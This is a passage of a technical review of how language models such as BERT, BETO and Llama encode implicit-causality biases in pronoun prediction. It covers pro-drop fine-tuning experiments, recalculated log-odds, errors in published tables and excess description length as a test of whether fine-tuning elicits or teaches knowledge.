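Most of the models favour the pronoun that refers to the object, even after subject-biased verbs. Davis and van Schijndel attribute this to a recency bias, because the object is nearer to the pronoun. Kementchedjhieva, Anderson and Søgaard (2021), in *John praised Mary because he?*, tested this idea in English by moving the "because" clause to the front, which puts the subject nearer to the blank. An example is "Because ___ was a dax, John praised Mary", where "dax" is an invented word. The models they tested became more balanced, but BERT still strongly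 favoured the object, so nearness explains only part of the preference.

The same team checked the English result verb by verb. Across 305 verbs, BERT's preferences correlated with people's at 0.58, or 0.65 after correcting for the model's general leanings, such as its preference for the object. The English effect is therefore more than a difference between two group averages.

### Why pro-drop was the suspect

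The Spanish and Italian models had the weakest results. Both languages usually omit subject pronouns, and in the annotated text that Davis and van Schijndel counted, pronouns were rarer as subjects in these languages than in Chinese. Chinese speakers can also omit a subject, but in the analysis Davis and van Schijndel cite, the missing subject can refer only to the subject of the preceding sentence. English normally requires a subject pronoun when there is no noun.

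The models' probabilities fit this account less well. The combined probability of the two pronouns in the blank, averaged over both kinds of verb, is 82% for English BERT and 86% for English RoBERTa. It is much lower for UmBERTo (7%), RuPERTa (16%) and Italian BERT (30%). But BETO's is about 55%, close to Chinese BERT's 57%, and GilBERTo's is 47%, close to Chinese RoBERTa's 46%. Low pronoun probability therefore can't explain why BETO and GilBERTo respond less to the verb than the Chinese models do.

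BETO's high figure for a pro-drop language may come from the test itself. A masked model has to fill the blank with a token, and an omitted pronoun isn't one. In a Spanish sentence like "porque ___ estaba allí" ("because ___ was there"), the model can predict "él" ("he"), "no" ("not") or "ya" ("already"), but it can't leave the position empty, as a Spanish speaker often would. The probability it assigns to words other than pronouns is therefore only an indirect measure of pro-drop.

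### Adding and removing pronouns

Targeted fine-tuning is brief further training meant to strengthen or weaken one chosen constraint. To weaken pro-drop, Davis and van Schijndel searched annotated Spanish and Italian text for verbs without a stated subject and inserted a pronoun that matched the verb in person and number. An Italian sentence such as "Ha telefonato ieri" ("called yesterday") would become "Lui ha telefonato ieri" or "Lei ha telefonato ieri". They alternated between "lui" ("he") and "lei" ("she"), which kept the added pronouns from systematically favouring either gender.

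For English and Chinese, they did the reverse and deleted subject pronouns, so "She called yesterday" would become "Called yesterday".

| Language | Change | Sentences | Pronouns changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | added | 4,000 | 5,559 |
| Italian | added | 3,798 | 4,608 |
| English | removed | 4,000 | 5,984 |
| Chinese | removed | 935 | 1,083 |

Davis and van Schijndel filtered out every verb that appeared in the test, so the models could not learn about "admired" or "frightened" directly. Each model went through its sentences three times, predicting hidden words, as is usual for masked models. If the training hid 15% of the tokens, as BERT's original training did, an Italian model had to predict an added pronoun only about 2,000 times in total. They estimated that the English sentences amounted to 0.003% of BERT's original training text.

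Any further training can change a model. Training on newspaper text, for example, might make it expect different words from those it learned on the web. Davis and van Schijndel therefore also trained a second copy of each model on the unaltered sentences. This copy is the proper baseline because the two copies' training data differ only in the pronouns.

A German study shows why a baseline is needed. *Instruction tuning modulates discourse biases in language models*, by Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues, compared how base models and versions trained further to follow instructions completed sentences with 38 German verbs. In two of three pairs of Llama models, the verb had no significant effect after "because" in the base version but a clear one after the extra training. The researchers suggest that the pattern was dormant in the base models. German normally requires subject pronouns, so further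 training can evidently strengthen a verb's effect without any pro-drop to weaken.

### What changed after the training

The next table gives the size of both effects in the original model, the baseline copy and the copy trained on the changed text. Positive numbers are differences in the direction that implicit causality predicts. The figures are differences between the printed averages, except for two English BERT figures marked with asterisks. Those two come from the confidence intervals because the printed averages appear to be wrong.

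| Model | Object effect: original | Baseline | Changed text | Subject effect: original | Baseline | Changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pronouns added* | | | | | | |
| BETO | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.03 or 0.03 |
| RuPERTa | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Italian BERT | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| UmBERTo | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
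| GilBERTo | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| *Pronouns removed* | | | | | | |
| English BERT | 0.20 | 0.12* | 0.14* | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| English RoBERTa | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Chinese BERT | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Chinese RoBERTa | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The Italian results are the most convincing. Both effects grew and became significant in all three models. The baseline copies hardly changed, so the growth came from the added pronouns rather than from a few thousand more sentences of Italian.

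The Spanish results are much weaker. BETO already had an object effect, and it stayed about the same size. Davis and van Schijndel report that a subject effect appeared, but the averages in their table show the opposite pattern. RuPERTa showed neither effect after training. The two pronouns' combined probability rose from about 16% to 78%, but the object pronoun had a probability of 0.48 after both kinds of verb, and the subject pronoun had 0.29 after one and 0.30 after the other. With so much probability on pronouns, pro-drop can no longer be hiding a difference, so Davis and van Schijndel concluded that RuPERTa lacks the knowledge.

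The paper describes the English effects as "severely diminished" after the removal of pronouns, but this compares the changed models with the originals. Much of the fall also occurred in the baseline copies, which were trained on ordinary English. Compared with the baseline, the object effect did not clearly shrink in either English model. In RoBERTa, its confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.13 with or without the pronouns. Only the subject effect fell further without them, from 0.06 to 0.03 in RoBERTa.

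An unchanged object effect in English BERT is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems. In the baseline copy, the object pronoun had a probability of 0.75 after object-biased verbs. Removing pronouns from the training text lowered this to 0.51. At that level, the same influence from the verb changes the probability slightly more than it does at 0.75. Introducing pro-drop should therefore shrink the effect only if the pronoun is already improbable or the penalty is large enough to make it so.

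The Chinese models fit the prediction better. Both effects fell by roughly half or more against the baseline, with only 935 changed sentences.

### Conflicts in the published figures

The conference version and the preprint contain the same figures, some of which conflict with one another or with the text. Most of these conflicts are minor, but a few affect what a reader should conclude.

The first concerns English BERT, for which the table gives the object pronoun a probability of 0.52 after subject-biased verbs in all three versions of the model. That is right for the original, but the confidence intervals for the object effect imply about 0.63 in the baseline copy and 0.37 in the copy trained without pronouns. The p-values agree with the intervals, so the repeated 0.52 is probably a copying error. If it were correct, it would mean that removing pronouns eliminated the object effect in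 English BERT, which would be the most dramatic result in the study.

For BETO after the addition of pronouns, the printed averages for the subject pronoun are 0.16 after object-biased verbs and 0.13 after subject-biased ones, the opposite of what implicit causality predicts. The text and the sign of the confidence interval both indicate an effect in the expected direction, so the two averages may have been swapped. This is the only new effect that the training produced in Spanish, so if the printed averages are right, the experiment uncovered no hidden knowledge in either Spanish model.

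The text also says that Chinese BERT lost its subject effect and kept a smaller object effect after training without pronouns. In the table, the object effect disappeared (p = 0.94) and the subject effect remained highly significant, so the model lost one effect in either case.

Chinese BERT's object effect may not have been significant to begin with. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.003 to 0.05. An interval that close to zero normally corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, but the printed value is 0.00003. At 0.03, the effect would miss the significance threshold of 0.0009, and the claim that every English and Chinese model showed both effects would no longer hold. The object effect in Chinese RoBERTa after pronouns were removed has the same problem.

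The text says that every Spanish and Italian model lacked at least one of the effects, although UmBERTo showed both. Its effects were tiny, but so were the single effects in the other Italian models.

Davis and van Schijndel published their sentences, their code and a script for reproducing the trained models. Anyone who wants to rely on the Spanish result can rerun BETO to determine the direction of the subject effect.

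### Comparing the two pronouns directly

Unlike the differences in probability above, the log-odds between the two pronouns should stay the same if pro-drop lowers both equally. Davis and van Schijndel did not report log-odds, but their averages allow a rough calculation. For Italian BERT before further training it goes as follows:

after object-biased verbs: ln(0.21 / 0.09) = 0.85

after subject-biased verbs: ln(0.19 / 0.11) = 0.55

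shift between verb types: 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30

A shift of 0.30 means that changing from a subject-biased to an object-biased verb multiplies the odds of the object pronoun by about 1.35. In English BERT the shift is 1.02, which multiplies them by about 2.8.

The next table gives the same calculation for every model. The values are estimates from the published averages, not results that Davis and van Schijndel reported. The estimates for English BERT use the corrected averages of 0.63 and 0.37. The second and third columns give the combined probability of the two pronouns.

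| Model | Both pronouns, original | Both pronouns, changed text | Shift in log-odds, original | Baseline | Changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English BERT | 82% | 51% | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.33 |
| English RoBERTa | 86% | 47% | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Chinese BERT | 57% | 31% | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| Chinese RoBERTa | 46% | 35% | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| BETO | 55% | 85% | 0.14 | 0.21 | −0.12 or 0.29 |
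| RuPERTa | 16% | 78% | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Italian BERT | 30% | 89% | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| UmBERTo | 7% | 86% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| GilBERTo | 47% | 95% | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Italian BERT's preference hardly changed, although the pronouns' combined probability nearly tripled. The shift was 0.30 before the training and 0.33 after it. In the original model, the object pronoun had 70% of the pronouns' probability after object-biased verbs and 63% after subject-biased ones. The same shares of the new totals would give the object pronoun probabilities of 0.62 and 0.56 after the training, and the actual figures were 0.63 and 0.56.

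This supports Davis and van Schijndel's account that the effect grew because the added pronouns let a preference the model already had show more strongly. It also means the preference was largely visible before fine-tuning. A tester would have found it in the original Italian BERT by comparing the two pronouns with each other instead of comparing each one's probability across verbs.

But the preference was still weak after the training. Italian BERT's shift was about a third of English BERT's, and GilBERTo's rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, still far below the English models'. The probabilities show the same shortfall. English BERT's original object effect was 0.20 and Italian BERT's was 0.02, and adding pronouns closed only 0.05 of that 0.18 gap. Pro-drop explains why a weak preference looked almost absent, but not why it was weak.

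The reverse experiment leads to the same conclusion. After training without pronouns, English RoBERTa gave the two pronouns 47% of the probability, the same as GilBERTo before any training, but its shift was still 0.59, compared with GilBERTo's 0.13. The training made pronouns less likely overall but did not remove the model's preference between them.

UmBERTo is the best candidate for a model with full-strength knowledge masked by a strong competing constraint. It gave the pronouns only 7% of the probability, yet its shift was about as large as English BERT's. The size of that shift is uncertain because it depends on probabilities printed as 0.009 and 0.02. With rounding, the shift could be anywhere from about 0.46 to 1.45, a range that includes the 0.53 calculated after the training. More exact figures could show either that UmBERTo's preference stayed the same or that it fell by half.

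### How far to trust the estimates

Rounding matters less where the probabilities are larger. Italian BERT's original shift could be between about 0.15 and 0.45, while English BERT's is between 0.94 and 1.09, so rounding cannot explain the gap between them.

A harder problem is that the log-odds of two averages can differ from the average of the log-odds. Suppose a model gives the object and subject pronouns probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10 in one sentence, and 0.01 and 0.08 in another. The odds are 8 to 1 for the object in the first and 8 to 1 against it in the second, so the log-odds average zero. But the averaged probabilities are 0.405 and 0.09, which give log-odds of 1.5 in favour of the object. Sentences in which pronouns are probable dominate the averages, and these may be unusual in a Spanish or Italian model. A tester could use the public code to calculate the log-odds for each sentence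 and then average them by verb.

The verbs also differ between languages, and the 40 Italian ones may have weaker biases than the English ones. Comparing each model with the human scores for the verbs it was tested on would account for this.

The log-odds would also be too flat if the models had learned to omit pronouns more readily for the person the verb favours. Adding pronouns might not undo this, because the added pronouns alternated between "he" and "she" and may have made both more likely to a similar degree, leaving the unequal part of the penalty in place. The small shifts in Italian BERT and GilBERTo may therefore still underestimate what these models have learned about verbs.

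### A rival explanation for Spanish

Kementchedjhieva and colleagues suggest that pro-drop makes implicit causality harder to learn in the first place. In English, the pronoun in "because she was so amazing" connects the explanation with one of the two people. Spanish text often lacks that pronoun, so a model gets less evidence about which person the verb favours. On this account, pro-drop interferes with learning during the original training, and weakening it afterwards can't make up for what the model didn't learn then.

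Their evidence comes from testing a case-sensitive version of BETO on 100 Spanish verbs from the same norms that Davis and van Schijndel used. Each verb appeared in 200 sentences with different names. They scored each verb from −100 to 100, according to how far the subject pronoun beat the object pronoun across those sentences. A penalty that lowers the probabilities of both pronouns in the same proportion should not affect this score. BETO's scores still correlated with people's at only 0.13, or 0.16 after the correction for general leanings, and neither correlation was significant. The corresponding correlations for a German BERT tested on 100 German verbs were 0.54 and 0.51.

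This fits BETO's small shift of 0.14 in log-odds. Simple masking would have left both measures near the English level. A test with 100 verbs can easily miss a weak correlation, so BETO may have learned a little about the verbs, but probably less than English BERT.

Both explanations can be true, since pro-drop could give a model less evidence during training and also make what it has learned harder to detect. Italian BERT seems to be such a case. Its preference was about a third as strong as English BERT's, and it became much easier to detect once pronouns were more probable. Separating the two effects would require training models from scratch on Spanish or Italian text with the dropped pronouns restored throughout. If the shift in log-odds then rose to the English level, missing evidence would be the main reason it had been smaller.

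### Testing without a pronoun

A tester can also avoid the blank by using words whose endings show gender. Michaelov and Bergen (2022), in *Do language models make human-like predictions about the coreferents of Italian anaphoric...*, used sentences like "Quando Maria ha chiamato Mario, era contenta" ("When Maria called Mario, she was happy"), where "contento" would mean that Mario was happy. They measured the surprisal of the second clause and checked whether it matched the pattern of Italians' reading times, which are shorter when the omitted pronoun refers to the subject.

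They tested 12 models against five such findings about people. Italian BERT reproduced three. UmBERTo reproduced none, but their version was trained on different text from the one in the 2021 study, so the result is weak evidence about the UmBERTo in the tables above. Three autoregressive multilingual models, with 2.9 to 7.5 billion parameters, reproduced all five.

None of these findings concerns implicit causality, but the same method would work for it, using sentences with verbs like "frightened" and "admired". An autoregressive model would also allow a more direct measure of pro-drop. After the Spanish for "the man admired the woman because", the model can continue with either a pronoun or the verb, so a tester can measure the probability it assigns to omitting the pronoun.

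## Did fine-tuning reveal the knowledge or teach it?

Brief fine-tuning on text with added pronouns increased the verb's effect on pronoun probabilities in all three Italian models. Davis and van Schijndel concluded that the models had already learned about implicit causality before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning is still training, so the added pronouns may have taught the models something new about verbs and causes.

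Comparing scores before and after fine-tuning can't show whether it revealed knowledge or taught it, because a model with hidden knowledge and a model with none can have the same scores at both points. A tester also has to consider what the training text could have taught, and how training on it would affect a model that lacks the knowledge.

### How much the safeguards rule out

The baseline copies, trained on unaltered sentences, rule out the simplest version of the objection, that any extra Italian text would have had the same effect. They can't rule out that the other copies learned something from the added pronouns, because the baseline training data didn't include those pronouns.

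Davis and van Schijndel also kept the test verbs out of the training text. How much this helps depends on how easily a model applies what it learns about one item to another. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, measured this for facts that are almost unrelated. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give the codes that two biomedical catalogues assign to their terms, such as HP:0001251 for "ataxia". Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of a code if at least one answer was right.

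For one catalogue, the researchers trained the model on 400 terms and tested it on others. Of the 379 held-out terms it had initially got wrong, it answered only 22 (5.8%) correctly at any point during 20 passes through the training data. Terms with latent knowledge were far more likely to be corrected, and the rest hardly ever were. When codes are arbitrary, improvement on held-out items is therefore good evidence that the model already had partial knowledge of them.

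Verbs are less arbitrary. If Hartshorne and Snedeker are right that a verb's bias follows from the kinds of subject and object it takes, a model that learned the bias of "adored" during fine-tuning could infer the bias of "admired". Holding out all the verbs of one kind would guard against this better than holding out individual verbs.

The small amount of training is also some evidence that fine-tuning didn't teach the knowledge. In the other catalogue, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 800 terms, with five wordings of each per pass. Codes with latent knowledge took an average of 2.9 passes to learn, and the others took 11.4. The real gap is larger, because the model still hadn't learned about 30% of the others after 20 passes. Davis and van Schijndel's three passes are closer to 2.9. But the model also quickly learned some codes that showed no sign of latent knowledge, so speed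 is better evidence about a large set of facts than about any one of them. Implicit causality may also be closer to a single pattern than to 800 separate facts.

The reverse experiment, in which Davis and van Schijndel removed pronouns from English and Chinese text, is less useful for answering this objection. It can show that rarer pronouns make implicit causality harder to detect, but not what the Italian models had learned before fine-tuning. A smaller effect after training can also mean that the model has forgotten something. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tracked 43 codes that their model got right before training, and it got 24 of them wrong at some point during the 20 training passes. These losses were much more common among terms that were left out of the training.

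RuPERTa, the Spanish model that showed no effect even after its pronouns became probable, is a more useful check. If adding pronouns teaches implicit causality, RuPERTa should have learned it too. But RuPERTa was trained on the altered Spanish text, and all the clear gains were in Italian. The other Spanish model, BETO, didn't clearly improve either, so the Italian sentences may have taught something that the Spanish ones did not. An Italian model that failed to improve would have been a better control.

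The log-odds estimates are the best evidence that fine-tuning did not teach the knowledge. If fine-tuning had taught Italian BERT about verbs, the verb should have had more influence on the model's choice between the two pronouns, but the log-odds hardly changed. The results for the other two Italian models are less clear. In Italian BERT, at least, fine-tuning seems to have revealed a weak preference that the model already had.

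### What an added pronoun could teach

A model can learn a verb's bias from a sentence only if the sentence shows which person the explanation is about. In the Italian for "Anna envied Paolo because was rich", which omits the pronoun, the adjective "ricco" is masculine, so the rich person is Paolo. The unaltered text also contains that clue, so both copies of the model could learn from it. Adding "lui" ("he") would repeat the clue in the tested position, and adding "lei" ("she") would contradict it.

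Davis and van Schijndel alternated between "lui" and "lei" when adding pronouns, so a pronoun's gender carried no information about the person. A model could learn from the gender only that the two pronouns are about equally common. If anything, this should weaken a preference that depends on the verb.

The added pronouns did match the verb in person and number. After "My brothers envied Paolo because", a singular pronoun refers to Paolo and a plural one to the brothers. But the verb ending gives the same information in the unaltered text, and a model predicting a hidden pronoun can infer its number from the next word without using "envied". Writing the pronoun out may still make the pattern easier to learn, as Kementchedjhieva and colleagues suggest for a model's original training. Only sentences with two people the pronoun could refer to and a causal link between the clauses could help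 in this way.

Fine-tuning can also fall between revealing and teaching, by organising information that was present but scattered. Gawin (2025), in *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, gave BERT pairs of concepts such as "wheel" and "car" and trained a simple classifier to identify which of three types of relation linked them from BERT's internal activity. The classifier was right 79% of the time, and BERT reached 90% after fine-tuning on the task. Pairs with the same relation had similar patterns of activity only after fine-tuning. Gawin concludes that the training induced this structure, but if the question is only whether the information was present, one could say that BERT already had most of it.

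### Controls that would settle it

Varying who the pronouns refer to would test whether the model learns anything from them. A tester could prepare one version of the Italian text with the correct pronouns, one with random pronouns, and one with every pronoun in the wrong gender. If the verb's effect grows by the same amount with all three, it grows because pronouns in general have become more probable. If it grows most with correct pronouns and shrinks or reverses with wrong ones, the model is learning from them. A version without any "because" sentences would show whether the model needs causal examples.

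Each version needs several runs because fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the sentences and which words to hide. A number called the seed determines these choices. Running each version with five or ten different seeds would show whether a change as small as the one in GilBERTo's log-odds is larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

The most informative control would be a model known to lack the knowledge, which a tester would probably have to build. One way is to train two small Italian models from scratch. The first gets ordinary text. For the second, the tester swaps the two names in half of the sentences like "Anna admired Paolo because he was brilliant", so that the verb no longer indicates whom the explanation is about. The swaps would have to cover explanations without "because" too, and the tester could use gendered adjectives to check that they had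 worked. Both models then get the same fine-tuning with added pronouns. The fine-tuning reveals existing knowledge if the effect appears only in the first model, and teaches that knowledge if the effect appears in both.

### Speed of learning as evidence

Liu, Schwartz and Smith introduced an earlier version of this test in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019). They studied models that did well on standard tests but badly on "challenge" sets built to expose weaknesses. They trained each model briefly on a few challenge examples, then tested it on both sets again. If the model now did well on both, they attributed its earlier failure to a lack of such examples in the original training data. If it still failed the challenge set, they attributed the failure to the model itself. If it improved on the challenge set but got worse on the standard one, the two sets probably differed in some way unrelated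 to the intended difficulty. Some challenge sets stopped being hard after this training, while others stayed hard.

Inoculation trains a model on the task it fails, so a quick recovery could mean that the model already had the knowledge or that it learned fast. Liu and colleagues didn't need to distinguish these explanations, because they were asking whether the failure came from the data or the model. Targeted fine-tuning is less ambiguous because it trains the model on the competing constraint instead of on the test.

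Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn the speed of learning into a measurement. They distinguish eliciting a capability, which means bringing out what a model already has, from teaching a new one. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), estimates how many bits of useful information a model takes in during fine-tuning:

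EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the surprisal of the correct answer to training example i, measured just before the model learns from that example. There are n training examples, and L is the average surprisal of the correct answers to new examples after training. If the model goes through the data several times, the sum includes only the first pass, but L is still measured on the finished model.

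To see what the sum measures, suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the answers one at a time in a code based on the model's current predictions, so an answer with a probability of 1/4 takes 2 bits. After each answer, both train their copies on it in exactly the same way. The sum is the total length of Alice's messages, and n × L is the number of bits she would need to send n new answers using the finished model. The difference is the information that has gone into the model and helps it with new questions.

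Random answers show why the subtraction is needed. If each answer is a coin toss, Alice needs about 1 bit to encode each one, and encoding a new answer with the finished model still takes 1 bit. EDL is then zero, however long the training lasts.

### A worked example

Suppose two models have to choose between "he" and "she". Both start by guessing, with a surprisal of 1 bit per answer, and after fine-tuning both average 0.2 bits on new examples. Fine-tuning only has to get the first model to apply a pattern it already encodes, but it has to teach the second model the pattern itself. The table gives invented surprisals for eight training examples.

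| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Lacks it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 5.6 |

Either finished model would need 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 bits to encode eight new answers. EDL is therefore 2.5 − 1.6 = 0.9 bits for the first model and 5.6 − 1.6 = 4.0 bits for the second. The two models' scores match each other both before and after training, but the second model needed more than four times as much information.

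The two cases should also respond differently to larger training sets. Donoway and colleagues illustrate teaching with a task made up of K separate things to learn, where each example covers one of them at random. If an unfamiliar item costs 1 bit and a familiar one costs nothing, the expected EDL after n examples is

EDL ≈ K × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)].

If a task depends on the biases of 100 verbs, a model that lacks them must learn each one separately, while a model that has already learned them all needs only a single answer, worth 1 bit, to identify the task.

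| Training examples | Knows the verbs: EDL | EDL per example | Must learn them: EDL | EDL per example | Final surprisal, must learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.02 | 9 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| 179 | 1 | 0.006 | 53 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.002 | 96 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

EDL per example falls from the start when the model already has the knowledge, because further examples add nothing. When the model has to learn it, EDL per example rises at first, because each new verb helps with more of the test, then falls once most verbs are familiar. In this formula, the peak comes at about 1.79 × K examples.

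In the first row, after only ten examples, the model without existing knowledge has the lower EDL because it has hardly learned anything yet. Its average surprisal on new examples is still 0.90 bits. A low EDL is evidence of existing knowledge only if the model has also improved a lot.

### What the experiments found

Donoway and colleagues summarise experiments from a companion paper, which appears to be *Bits That Count* (2026). The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters. The predicted curves appeared on arithmetic and reasoning tasks, and EDL fell to nearly zero when the experimenters shuffled the answers.

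One experiment nearly supplies the control that the pronoun study lacks. The experimenters first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual symbol, then measured how much information it needed for a related task. The teaching cut that amount by a factor of about 10 to 100 and changed the curve from the teaching shape to the eliciting one. Because the experimenters knew which models had the skill, this result supports the measure much better than a curve from a model whose knowledge is in doubt.

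*Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can sometimes elicit much of a model's best performance, and that teaching takes orders of magnitude more information than eliciting. The tasks also included reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. Neither paper tested anything like implicit causality.

A related approach limits how much of the model can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. So few parameters can hardly store a new skill, which makes this a promising test for hidden knowledge. Donoway and colleagues report that methods that train only a small set of parameters begin to fall behind full fine-tuning at about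 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter when eliciting an existing skill, and at more than 1 bit when teaching a new one.

### Using the measure on pronouns

The total EDL for Davis and van Schijndel's fine-tuning would largely reflect the Italian models learning that pronouns were now common, so it would not answer the question. A tester could exclude that learning by scoring only the choice between "lui" and "lei", using each pronoun's share of their combined probability. Because the added pronouns alternated regardless of who was meant, EDL for that choice should be close to zero, as with random answers. A clearly positive value would mean that the added text contained a usable pattern.

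Testing for hidden knowledge of implicit causality requires a different training set. A tester could train BETO on sentences whose pronouns follow the human biases, hold back some verbs for the final test, and again score only the choice between the two pronouns. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer because a model often learns the expected answer format before it learns anything about the task. If BETO already knows the biases, a few examples should be enough, and EDL per example should fall from the start. Giving the same training to a model built without that knowledge would show what the results look like when fine-tuning has to teach the biases.

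Even a clearly low EDL wouldn't prove that BETO knew the biases before fine-tuning. BETO might distinguish verbs like "frightened" from verbs like "admired" but never have connected the difference with causes. A few examples could supply that connection, and the model would then get all the verbs right. EDL would be low in this case too, because it measures only how much information was missing.

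EDL also depends on how the model learns. With a very low learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), even a model that knows the answers will improve slowly, and its early errors will add to the sum. Comparisons therefore need to use the same training procedure. Donoway and colleagues add that EDL doesn't show whether a better prediction comes from understanding or from exploiting a superficial regularity. Their theory covers training on questions with given answers, and they leave other methods, such as reinforcement learning, to later work.

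### Instruction tuning in German

Instruction tuning, which often uses examples of good answers and people's preferences between answers, changes a model far more broadly than adding pronouns does. Research on implicit causality since 2021 gives reason to suspect that this training matters. Tests of GPT-2 and BERT found effects that were small, absent or reversed, whereas Cai and colleagues found stronger effects in ChatGPT and Vicuna, a much smaller chat model, than in people. ChatGPT and Vicuna are both larger than the earlier models and instruction-tuned, so the comparison doesn't show whether size or tuning made the difference.

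*Implicit Causality-biases in humans and LLMs* (Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of size alone by having ten base models of up to 7.5 billion parameters continue German sentences. After "and so", nine of the ten models referred to different people depending on the kind of verb. After "because", the kind of verb had a significant effect only on the German version of BLOOM with 6.4 billion parameters. That model's share of references to the subject differed by 30 percentage points between the two kinds of verb, compared with 78 points for people. All ten models also favoured the object more than people did.

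Kankowski and colleagues later compared base and instruction-tuned versions of the three Llama models and Mistral NeMo, which has 12 billion parameters. Each model wrote 6,080 continuations, half after "because" and half after "and so". People reverse their choice between these connectives, so their share of references to the subject after "because" correlates at −0.94 across verbs with their share after "and so".

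| Model | Correlation, base | Correlation, tuned | Verb effect after "because" | Verb effect after "and so" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.07 | −0.16 | neither version | tuned only |
| Llama 3B | 0.09 | −0.72 | tuned only | both versions |
| Llama 8B | −0.08 | −0.74 | tuned only | both versions |
| Mistral 12B | −0.73 | −0.92 | both versions | both versions |

The correlations were not significant in either version of Llama 1B. Tuned Mistral came closest to people, though its preferences were sometimes stronger than theirs. After "admired" and similar verbs followed by "and so", it referred to the subject 96% of the time, compared with 78% for people.

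A second experiment ended the prompt with a comma, so the model could choose how to continue. People wrote explanations 81% of the time. The base models did so only 15–17% of the time, regardless of size, and tended to describe what happened at the same moment instead. Tuning raised the share of explanations to between 41% and 93% in every model except Llama 1B, which was at 12% after tuning. In the two larger Llama models, the share rose only for verbs like "admired", while Mistral reached 93% overall. These shares exclude continuations that the automatic analysis couldn't classify, which made up 8% to 51% of the total.

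The jump in explanations is hard to interpret because the experiment included only verbs with strong implicit causality. People also explain more after these verbs than after others, which is why the tendency to explain counts as a property of the verbs. A tuned model that gave explanations after every verb would score just as highly. Testing ordinary verbs in the same prompts would show whether Mistral's 93% has anything to do with implicit causality.

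### Whether the pattern was dormant

Kankowski and colleagues call the patterns dormant in the base models, meaning that a model first learns the kinds of verb from ordinary text and tuning then strengthens the biases that go with them. The "and so" results support the first part of this claim for the two larger Llama models, whose base versions already treated the two kinds of verb differently. This doesn't show that the base versions had connected the verbs with causes.

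The authors' own explanations sound more like teaching. Conversations used for tuning may contain more explicit causal links than ordinary text, and people who rate answers may prefer those that follow the usual biases. The study has none of the safeguards in Davis and van Schijndel's experiment. It has no copy of each model tuned on comparable data without those features, and it could not exclude the test verbs from the data because the developers keep it private. The amount of training is also unknown.

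The paper relies heavily on Llama 1B, arguing that tuning couldn't awaken a bias in a model that had never learned the two kinds of verb. But its results show that the tuned model distinguished them after "and so", although the base model had not. Either the base model already had this knowledge, in which case its poor performance was not evidence that the knowledge was missing, or tuning taught it something, which contradicts the claim that tuning only awakens what is already there. A model with 1 billion parameters may also learn less than a larger one from the same training, which would explain its failure after "because" without appealing to dormant knowledge.

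The two versions of each model also did slightly different tasks. The tuned models received an instruction to continue the sentence, while the base models received only the fragment. Some of the difference in their results could come from the instruction.

The method used to generate continuations could also have hidden a preference in the base models. Kankowski and colleagues searched for highly probable sentences and recorded whom each sentence was about, not the probability of each pronoun. Suppose a base model's log-odds favour the object over the subject by 3 after "admired" and by 1 after "fascinated". The object then has a probability of about 95% after "admired" and 73% after "fascinated", but a search for the most probable continuation would choose the object both times, so the results would not show the verb effect. This is a real possibility if the base Llama models favour the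 object as strongly as the ten models in the earlier study.

Anyone can check this, because the Llama and Mistral models are open. A tester could measure the log-odds between "er" ("he") and "sie" ("she") after the German "because" in the base versions, using each verb with both orders of the names. A clear difference between the two kinds of verb would justify calling the pattern dormant. If there is no difference, the tester could then tune a base model on public instruction data with every causal sentence removed. If the effect appeared after "because" in the tuned model, it could not have come from causal examples in the tuning data.

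## Looking for the knowledge inside the model

Fine-tuning changes the model under test, which makes it hard to tell whether the model already had the knowledge or learned it from the fine-tuning. A tester can avoid this problem by leaving the model unchanged and examining its internal states, the numbers it computes for each word at each layer when making a prediction. The standard version of BERT computes 768 of these numbers per word in every layer. If they separate "admired" from "frightened" in the right way, the model at least encodes the difference, even if its pronoun probabilities hardly show it.

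### Training a classifier on internal states

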